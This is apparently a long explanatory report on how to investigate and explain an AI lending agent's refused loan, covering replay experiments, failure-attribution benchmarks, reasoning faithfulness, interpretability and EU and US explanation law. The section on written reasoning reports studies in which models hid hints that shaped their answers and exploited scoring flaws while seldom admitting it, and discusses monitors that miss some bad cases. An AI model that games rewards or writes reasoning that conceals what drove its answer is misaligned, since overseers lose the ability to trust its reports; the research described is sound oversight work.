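In support of his record-keeping requirements, Mahale cites the lab's experiment, which ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model. The runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed. The lab then replaced the relevant arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

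Making output repeatable slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the lab's improved routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to a widely used program for running models. A lender that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable output if it accepts slower answers, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the developer offers.

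Writing "New York City" instead of "Queens" harms nobody, but in the loan case the near-tie could be between "1,400" and "1,800". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that write out long reasoning are especially affected, because small rounding differences in their early tokens can grow into different chains of thought. It also reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors alters the output, so a replay on new hardware may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the application.

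One rerun with one changed figure therefore proves very little. The investigator first needs to rerun the decision many times with nothing changed, to see how often the result varies anyway. Mahale calls this a null replay, and would not let anyone report an effect smaller than this variation. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for testing explanations of agent failures, includes a similar control. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) says that ReplayRCA pairs each changed action with a placebo, a rerun that keeps the original action.

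Suppose the investigator replays the last part of the loan decision 100 times with the tool's original "fail" result, and the agent recommends refusal 97 times. In another 100 replays, the tool receives $1,800 and returns "pass", and the agent recommends refusal 6 times. The three approvals in the first set show how much the recommendation varies by chance. The difference of 91 refusals between the sets is far too large to be due to chance, so the investigator can be confident that the income figure changed the recommendation.

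### Finding the step that made the difference

The same method can test any step of a run. The investigator redraws that step, lets the rest of the run continue, and compares the average outcome with the original. But the investigator has to decide how to handle the random choices in later steps, and a poor decision can make an irrelevant step look as important as the one that mattered.

Mahale shows this with a chain of four steps, simple enough to work out by hand. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

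- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, also a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call. It copies the result of step 1 with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise reverses it.

The outcome is a weighted sum of the retrieval, $a_1$, and the tool call, $a_3$:

$$y = w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_3, \qquad w = 0.5.$$

In the run under investigation, the retrieval produced a 1 and the tool call copied it, so the outcome was 1. A step's score is the average outcome after redrawing that step, minus the original outcome of 1.

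Suppose every later step also gets new random numbers. After the investigator redraws step 0, the retrieval flips its coin again and averages 0.5. The tool call follows the retrieval and also averages 0.5, so the average outcome is 0.5 and step 0 scores −0.50. If the investigator redraws the retrieval instead, the average outcome is again 0.5, so the retrieval also scores −0.50. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no amount of extra data could separate them.

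Now suppose the later steps reuse their original random numbers. Redrawing step 0 changes nothing, because the retrieval gives the same result as before, so step 0 scores 0. Redrawing the retrieval produces a 1 half the time, and the outcome is 1. The other half of the time it produces a 0, which the tool call copies, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.5, so the retrieval still scores −0.50.

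| Step | Score, later randomness redrawn | Score, later randomness held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1, decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the loan case, the agent could tidy up the format of the applicant's address in step 0 and read the payslips in step 1. Say it uses all three payslips about half the time. If an investigator replays the run from the address step, with fresh randomness afterwards, about half the refusals will turn into approvals because the agent gets another chance to read the payslips. The investigator might wrongly conclude that the address mattered, which would be alarming, since addresses can stand in for ethnicity. If the replay reuses the original random numbers, the decision changes when the investigator changes how the agent read the payslips, but not when they change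 the address format.

#### When a decisive step scores zero

Holding the randomness fixed has a weakness of its own. In one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval instead of copying it. If the investigator reuses the random number that caused the reversal, the outcome is

$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,(1-a_1) = 0.5,$$

whatever the retrieval produced. Its two effects cancel exactly, so the decisive step scores zero, just like the irrelevant ones. More replays would not help, because the zero is not a sampling error.

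The investigator can expose the cancellation by holding the tool call at its original result and redrawing only the retrieval. The average outcome then moves by 0.25, which shows that the retrieval did affect it. Mahale calls this change the direct effect. However, the system may rarely produce this combination of retrieval and tool result. When the redraw changes the retrieval, the original tool result would have followed only one time in ten, so he treats the split between direct and indirect effects as approximate.

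Something similar could happen with a loan. A low income counts against the applicant, but it might also lead the agent to test a longer loan with smaller repayments. If the investigator corrects the income, both effects disappear and the recommendation may stay the same. The investigator would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent ignored her income.

A step can also score zero because redrawing it never changes its result. The affordability calculator always gives the same result for the same figures, so it would score zero however decisive the calculation was. Instead of redrawing the step, the investigator has to force a different figure into it. Mahale therefore recommends reading every zero alongside the proportion of redraws that changed the step.

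#### Two rules that name different steps

People can calculate the effects correctly and still disagree about which step to name as the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), by Jaineet Shah, picks the last step that still has a measurable effect. When Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of his chain, he got the tool call every time. With randomness held fixed, the step with the largest effect was the retrieval in 52 of those runs.

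Mahale doesn't think either rule is wrong. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became settled, and the other finds the step whose own action made the difference to the outcome. The lender's engineers might want the first, since it shows them the last step where they could have stopped a bad refusal. The applicant cares more about the second, because it leads to the payslips. A company that reports a single "cause" should say which rule it used, especially if the choice of rule changes which company is blamed.

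#### From four coin flips to a language model

Nobody has yet shown how well this works on a real lending agent. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether the records companies keep would identify the causal steps, but he had no live system to run it on. His chain proves that some methods can fail, but not how often they fail in practice.

Holding randomness fixed is also harder with a language model than with coin flips. Changing one word in the replay changes the model's probabilities for the next token, so the same random number may select a different token. Mahale simulated two runs in which 18% of the probability had moved to other tokens. The best possible method keeps such runs in agreement 82% of the time. Reusing the random number kept them in agreement only 0.4% to 63% of the time, and the lowest figure came from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, close to the size real models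 use. The best method needs the probabilities from the original run, so Mahale asks companies to store them despite the cost.

These tests also change one step at a time, so they can miss causes that work together. In the loan case, correcting the agent's use of the payslips would help the applicant only if the stranger's debt were also left out of the calculation. The investigator should test the two corrections separately and then together.

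### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computing, so researchers have tried giving the log to a language model and asking it where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test of this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of several agents working together on research questions. Three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

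The experts found this difficult. They spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed the cases. They judged which step was decisive by reading the log and did not rerun the system to check.

The models did much worse. The best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. On the longer logs, which came from a hand-built system, the best method identified the right step only 8.77% of the time. Telling the model the correct answer to the original question didn't help much. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that even with that answer, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, strong models at the time, found the step in only about 30% of the automatically generated logs.

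Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the same benchmark in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short logs, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long logs, which average 29 steps, with 39.3%, compared with about 3% for guessing on a log of that length. But the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the best score on long logs probably represents 11 correct answers.

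Zheng and colleagues also cite results from the TraceElephant benchmark showing that access to full execution traces can substantially improve the accuracy of attribution. Some of the remaining errors are therefore probably due to information missing from the logs. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) adds that many commercial models don't expose their reasoning, so anyone studying their failures can only attribute causes within the visible part of the record.

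It is unclear how far to trust any of these scores. *ReplayRCA* points out that an annotator's choice of step is a judgement, so a model loses a point if it names a different step that would be an equally good place to fix the run. It also cites a finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing test suites. On failures where a replay confirmed the decisive step, the same strategy did little better than chance.

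A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, is meant to avoid this problem by using failures with a known cause. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) reports that these are created by inserting errors into successful runs. But inserted errors can be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found weaknesses in three benchmarks, including Who&When Pro, that let a simple predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps. On one of the three benchmarks, blaming every agent tied with GPT-4.1 on a standard measure. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some Who&When Pro failures still have several acceptable answers.

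Several recent methods use a model only to suggest a cause, then test the suggestion by replay. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody should blame an earlier step without such a test. DoVer, a method described in *Repairs for Whom?*, accepts a repair if it works in two of three replays. But if the agent would have succeeded 30% of the time without a repair, a useless repair would still pass about 22% of the time. *Repairs for Whom?* also warns that something is lost when a different model performs the replay, as might happen if the developer has retired the original.

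The loan officer's employer could use a model that is right four times out of ten on long logs to decide where to start replaying, but shouldn't report the model's answer to the regulator as a finding. All these benchmarks also begin with a run that everyone agrees was a failure, whereas part of the dispute in the loan case is whether the refusal was wrong.

### What the model wrote

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the transcript may contain a paragraph that seems to explain the refusal. That explanation is faithful only if it includes the factors that produced the refusal.

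*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and another was an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the reason, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

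When the models left out the hint, their reasoning was on average longer than when they admitted using it, and they often constructed an argument for the hinted option. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

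Both models are obsolete, and nobody should apply the 25% to a current one, but the experiment's design is still useful. The lender could test its own agent the same way by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's first name. If the recommendation changes more often within these pairs than between identical applications, and the reasoning never mentions names, then the reasoning is unfaithful about a factor a regulator would care about.

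Later work has been more encouraging about the related question of whether reading a model's reasoning helps people catch misbehaviour. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, summarises a 2025 OpenAI study with 13 tests. Some changed something in the model's surroundings and checked whether a reader of the reasoning could detect the effect on the model's behaviour. Reading the reasoning worked much better than watching actions alone. Longer reasoning was generally more informative, follow-up questions helped, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made the reasoning much less useful.

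This is compatible with Anthropic's result. OpenAI scored monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they caught by the share of good cases they correctly cleared. A monitor that caught 80% of bad cases and cleared 90% of good ones would score 0.72. It might be very useful for choosing which of 10,000 daily decisions to review, but it would still miss one bad case in five, and the applicant's refusal could be among those missed. Evidence that reasoning is informative across many decisions doesn't show that it is complete for any one of them. Length is also a poor guide to completeness, since long reasoning can give a monitor more information and still leave out the factor that mattered.

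An investigator can easily check some statements in the model's reasoning against the tool's log. If the model wrote "monthly income: $1,400" just before it called the tool, the investigator can confirm from the log that it used that figure. The investigator can also use the log to disprove a statement that the model had averaged three payslips. A remark that the applicant's employment "looks unstable" has no matching entry, so the investigator would have to test it by changing the employment details and replaying the decision.

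The written reasoning is also part of the input for everything the model writes after it, so an investigator can edit the reasoning and see what changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the final answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If the agent still recommends refusal after the investigator deletes the sentence about caution, that sentence probably didn't cause the refusal.

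None of this works unless the lender receives the reasoning. Some developers show customers only a summary, which another model may have written. A summary can leave out the sentence that mattered, and the investigator can't edit a sentence in the summary and replay the original reasoning from that point.

### What took place inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. They need the model's weights and the exact input, so in practice only the developer can do this for a private model, but anyone can study an openly available one.

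In his 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt describes tools like those published by Transluce, the lab he co-founded. The first step is to find out what makes each neuron active and describe it in ordinary language. People can't do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so smaller language models write the descriptions, which Steinhardt says are as good as human ones or slightly better. An interface called Monitor then shows users which of the described neurons were active while a model was producing an answer.

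Steinhardt mentions the puzzle of why models often answered that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. In Transluce's demonstration with a Llama model, Monitor showed active neurons connected with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. These associations may have caused the error, because 9/8 comes before 9/11 in a calendar and verse 9:8 comes before verse 9:11. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model got the comparison right. Suppressing them was essential to test the explanation, because many neurons are active during any answer and most of them don't affect it.

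Anthropic uses a more elaborate method, which breaks a model's activity into patterns that researchers can label, then traces how one influences the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that one route estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, in which you add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1.

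Here the second and third kinds of "why" clearly had different answers. The written explanation described a correct way to add the numbers, but not what had happened inside the model. An investigator with only the transcript would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

The method is still far from usable on a credit application. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the results took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, whereas an application with three payslips and a credit report contains thousands of words.

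An approach that takes less computation is to train a probe, a simple program that reads one particular fact from a model's internal activity. Sisodia describes probes from Berkeley that recover statements such as "Greg is a nurse". When hidden instructions, planted triggers or gender bias distorted a model's answers, the probes were more accurate than the answers about the facts in the text. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to find the faulty step in an agent's log. With a small Qwen model, a probe succeeded on 47.6% of the short logs, while the best method of prompting the same model succeeded on 14.3%.

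Zheng and colleagues conclude that such models contain information about the faulty step that they fail to express. That may be right, but they trained the probes on labels from the same benchmark, so a probe could have learned where the annotators tended to place the fault. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information was present. If a probe found that the lending agent's model had registered the stranger's debt, the debt might still have played no part in the refusal.

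#### When analysts disagree

If internal evidence is to support a finding against a company, two competent analysts should be able to reach the same conclusion from it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers had already studied this task in detail and looked for its circuit, the small set of internal connections that produces the answer.

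Finding a circuit involves choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the damage. Mahale identified seven such choices and took every option from published software. He ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 found a circuit, and used fixed rules to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a developer might file under the EU's AI Act. There were nine different statements. If $p_c$ is the share of analyses that led to statement $c$, the chance that two analyses disagree is approximately

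$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2 = 0.732.$$

In 73.2% of pairs of analyses, the two gave different explanations of the behaviour. The most common explanation, supported by 41.1% of the analyses, was a large circuit mainly in the model's early layers. The second most common, supported by 28.5%, was a small circuit mainly in the late layers. A regulator who received one report of each kind could not tell which was right.

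The 73.2% figure somewhat overstates the conflict, because many pairs disagreed about the size of the circuit, which depends heavily on a cutoff the analyst chooses. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour came from. Making all analysts use the same measure of damage, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the original figure only to 59.4%.

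Among circuits of the same size, the statements were more stable than those derived from randomly chosen connections, so the circuits weren't meaningless. But the typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and knowing which sentences one circuit got right barely helped to predict which ones the other would. It is therefore hard to argue that the analysts had found the same mechanism and described it differently.

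These results cover one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run his planned replication on a second model. He also didn't test Transluce's or Anthropic's methods, which work differently. His objection applies less to their best findings, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw the answer change. Analysts can test whether suppressing a group of neurons corrects the comparison, but labelling that group "Bible verses" is more open to dispute.

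Mahale proposes a sensible test for anyone who wants to file internal evidence. The developer should list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report what share of them support the filed statement. The best-supported statement reached 41.1%, far below even the most lenient threshold he considered, 80%. A regulator using the test wouldn't have to decide which analysis was correct.

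### What an investigator may claim

An investigator writing up the refused loan could use each kind of evidence, as long as the wording matches what it can support.

| Evidence | A claim it supports | A claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's log and the affordability rule | The check failed on an income of $1,400 and would have passed on $1,800 with no other debts | The agent would then have recommended approval |
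| Repeated replays with a null replay for comparison | Correcting the income cut refusals from 97 in 100 to 6 in 100 | The income was the only cause, or a step that scored zero did nothing |
| A model's opinion about the faulty step | The investigator tested this step first | This step caused the refusal |
| Written reasoning | The model wrote that it chose the lowest payslip to be cautious | Caution is the reason it chose that payslip |
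| Neurons or circuits whose alteration changed the answer | This activity contributed to the answer in the tested cases | This is how the model decides loans |
| A circuit that nobody tested by intervention | One analysis, with stated settings, points to these parts of the model | The model's behaviour comes from these parts |

The first two rows would probably be enough to decide the applicant's case. She was refused because the agent used only one payslip. The bureau's mistake didn't cause this refusal, because the debt never reached the tool, but it could cause her next one. If the agent used only the lowest payslip in 40 of another hundred replays of the payslip step, the lender would also know that the fault was not a one-off and that it should look for other applicants with uneven pay.

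The investigator may never find out why the model used the lowest payslip. The developer will want to know, because it has to fix the fault without creating another, but the applicant doesn't need to know why to show that the agent got her income wrong.

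## Explaining a decision to the person it affected

The applicant needs much less information than the investigator gathered, and she needs it sooner. She needs to know why the lender refused her, whether the refusal rests on a mistake she can contest, and what would have to change for a new application to succeed. The $1,400 income figure would give her most of this, because she can compare it with what she earns.

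If the lender sent her the raw log, she would have little chance of recognising that figure as the entry that mattered, because it would be one argument of one tool call among thousands of words of instructions, credit data and version numbers. The log also records only what happened, and she wants to know what would have happened with a different income. So somebody has to turn the record into an explanation, and that person also decides what to leave out.

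### Rights in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is a decision that is necessary for a contract, but the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

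A company can try to avoid these duties by arguing that somebody else made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused her a loan, the claimant asked SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

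The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If the CJEU had read the law more narrowly, the agency would have owed the claimant no explanation, and the lender generally couldn't have given her one because it didn't have the information.

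The lender in the loan case runs the agent itself, so the ruling doesn't directly cover it. But if the lender's officers confirm nearly every refusal the agent recommends, the applicant can argue by analogy that the recommendation is the decision. The lender will reply that the officers decide. The record of their reviews, including how long each file stayed open, therefore helps determine which rights the applicant has.

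In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" involves. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

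An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data, in a concise form that the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For profiling like this, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The company must give an explanation even if its system is complex.

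The word "actually" is important in that ruling because CK had received an explanation that was easy to follow but apparently wrong. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain how it reached the real one.

The judgment also separates the logic of a decision from the data behind it. The general right of access lets people check whether data about them is correct, regardless of whether a person or a machine made the decision. The applicant could therefore ask for the income figure the lender used, even if the loan officer had studied her file for an hour. This only helps if the lender saved the figure, and a default trace would not contain it.

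### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it still applies when a human makes the final decision. According to the text in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". The duty to explain falls on the deployer, such as a lender, rather than on the system's developer.

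The article does not mention how the system produced its output. The lender could write that an AI system recommended refusal, an officer confirmed it, and the application failed an affordability check. This arguably covers both parts, but the applicant would still not know that her payslips had been misread.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the income figure is a main element of the decision. This seems the better reading, since an explanation can hardly be meaningful to someone who can't tell from it whether the lender got her income right. But even a court that read Article 86 generously would struggle to find a duty to explain why the model chose the lowest payslip, and the lender may not know why it did.

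The right is also limited to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and to people who consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the right's practical impact may be limited because the GDPR right overshadows it. That is probably true of fully automated refusals. For a refusal that an officer actually reviewed, Article 86 would be the main source of a right to an explanation, most likely from December 2027, when the high-risk rules apply.

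### Credit refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), it is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

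The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that two years was too short.

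ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) gives an example of how exact the stated reason for a decision has to be. A bank turned down a mortgage applicant who was not a permanent resident. He earned enough, but the bank couldn't reasonably determine that his income would continue. The journal advised against both "insufficient income" and "immigration status", because neither was the actual reason. It suggested wording about the continuation or stability of income.

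In the loan case, "income insufficient for the amount requested" would correctly name a factor, because the agent did use income. The applicant would probably conclude that she earns too little. "Too many existing debts" would be the wrong reason, because the stranger's debt never reached the affordability tool. A lender that hadn't recorded the figures passed to the tool couldn't tell which of the two reasons to send.

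The official interpretation has separate rules for scoring systems and for judgement by a person. Where a lender uses both, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. The interpretation doesn't mention language models, but if the officer only confirmed the agent's recommendation, the lender should look for the reasons in what the agent did.

#### Which guidance still stands

In 2022 the CFPB said in a circular that lenders could not excuse a failure to give specific reasons for a decision by claiming that their algorithms were too complicated, opaque or new. In a second circular, 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it wasn't the real one.

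Neither is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal may not be final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation.

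National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. The two are so close in number and subject that the trade site may have confused them. A lender should find the text of Circular 2026-03 before relying on it.

The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on any circular. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, most notably by removing liability for neutral lending rules that harm a protected group more than others. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* doesn't list refusal notices among the core changes.

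Colorado goes further than the federal rules. Under the law that replaced its 2024 AI act, a consumer who gets an adverse outcome can ask for the personal data used in the decision, have errors corrected and request human review where that is commercially reasonable. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that a company refusing review because of cost or feasibility must give specific evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement. The right to see the data would help the loan applicant most, since it would show her the $1,400 figure.

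### Main reasons and what would change the outcome

The American notice gives an applicant the main reasons for a refusal, while the CJEU suggested telling her what would have changed the result. These can be very different explanations, even for a simple formula. Suppose another lender uses a scorecard with no AI agent:

$$\text{score} = 300 + 2I + 5Y - 3D,$$

where $I$ is yearly income in thousands of dollars, $Y$ is years at the current address and $D$ is the share of income that goes on debt, in percent. The pass mark is 300. A man with an income of $40,000, two years at his address and a debt ratio of 35% scores

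$$300 + 80 + 10 - 105 = 285.$$

A reference applicant with $45,000, six years and 25% scores 345. The table compares him with that applicant, and then with the pass mark.

| Factor | His value | Reference value | Points he loses | Single change that reaches 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 35% | 25% | 30 | 5 percentage points less |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | 20 | 3 more years |
| Income | $40,000 | $45,000 | 10 | $7,500 more |

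If the lender gives two main reasons for rejecting the applicant, they will be his debt and his time at his address, which he can only wait to improve. His income won't be listed, even though a raise of $7,500 would be enough to get him approved. This is because the main reasons come from comparing him with someone else, while the changes that would get him approved are worked out from the pass mark.

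The main reasons also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The CFPB accepts a comparison with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the reference applicant above is the average of all applicants, and the borderline group averages $50,000 in income, three years at their address and 37% on debt, which gives a score of 304. The man scores 20 points lower than the borderline group on income and 5 lower on address, but 6 higher on debt. Income is now the main reason for his refusal, and debt is no longer a reason.

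A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions because a company can give one without explaining the whole system. It doesn't need a reference applicant, but it has other problems. For example, real changes rarely affect one factor alone, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) points out.

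The scorecard shows this too. The man pays $14,000 a year on his debts, so a higher income also lowers his debt ratio. If that payment stays the same, he reaches 300 with an income of about $43,400, which is a raise of $3,400 and less than half of what the table suggests.

### Why an agent is harder to explain

The scorecard assigns points to each factor, so anyone can subtract one applicant's points from another's. A language model that reads payslips and a covering letter doesn't produce points for each factor. The lender could swap in one fact at a time from a reference applicant and replay the decision, but the effect of each change would depend on what else was in the file. Analysts can also disagree about which step of the same run to name as the cause, as Mahale's two rules showed. The lender could quote the reasons in the model's written reasoning, but they may have had no influence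 on the decision.

Counterfactuals have a different problem, because they can describe the calculation correctly and still mislead the applicant about what needs to change. The $500 repayment would have passed the affordability check at a monthly income of $1,667, so the lender could tell the applicant that she needed $267 more. But her average income is already $1,800, and the lender needs to read her payslips properly.

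Like replays, counterfactuals can mislead if they correct only one mistake at a time. If the agent had used the lowest payslip and counted the stranger's debt, correcting the income alone would give repayments of $650 against a limit of $540, and correcting the debt alone would give $500 against $420. The lender could truthfully say that neither mistake changed the outcome, even though correcting both would give $500 against $540 and the applicant would pass.

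With an agent, the smallest change that reverses a decision may have nothing to do with creditworthiness. It could be the order in which the applicant uploaded her payslips. That would be useless to her as advice, but it would give her strong grounds for a complaint. The lender also can't promise that a corrected application would have succeeded, because in the investigator's replays the agent still recommended refusal 6 times in 100 after the affordability check passed.

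Given all this, the lender does better to explain the calculation it can verify and say which figures went into it. A letter to the applicant could read:

> We refused your application because repayments of $500 a month would be more than 30% of your monthly income, which we took to be $1,400. We counted no other debts. The application would have passed this check with a monthly income of $1,667 or more. An AI system read your documents and recommended refusal, and a loan officer confirmed it. If the income figure is wrong, you can reply with your payslips and a different officer will review the decision.

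She would probably find the mistake within a minute, three months before any investigator looked at the case. Most of the letter goes beyond what Regulation B requires, but it takes almost no extra work, because ordinary software can copy the figures from the record of the tool call. The lender shouldn't ask a language model to work out the reason from her file, because the model might produce a more convincing reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

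### Whether explanations help people find errors

Much of the evidence on explanations is discouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, had people answer questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

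Studies of language models have found similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

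*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a more hopeful result. People solved mazes with an AI system's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when the explanations made the system's answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. This fits the finding about sources and suggests that citing the $1,400 figure would be more useful than a paragraph about the applicant's financial stability.

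Almost all of these participants were, like the loan officer, judging advice on a question in which they had no personal stake. The applicant has more reason to check, and she knows her own income. Research on people in her position has often measured how fair a decision seems to them, but a letter can seem fair and still hide the error. For example, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people how just they found hypothetical decisions, including loan refusals, that came with different styles of explanation.

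A lender could test its own letters by giving volunteers invented files and refusal letters, some with a planted mistake. It should count how many mistakes the volunteers find and how many correct decisions they dispute. If a new letter only raises their trust, it hasn't helped them judge whether a decision was right.

### What users of agents see

The loan officer needs to see different information than the applicant does, because the officer can still stop the refusal. The most useful screen would show the $1,400 next to the amounts on all three payslips. It should take these figures from the tool call and the documents, not from the agent's own summary.

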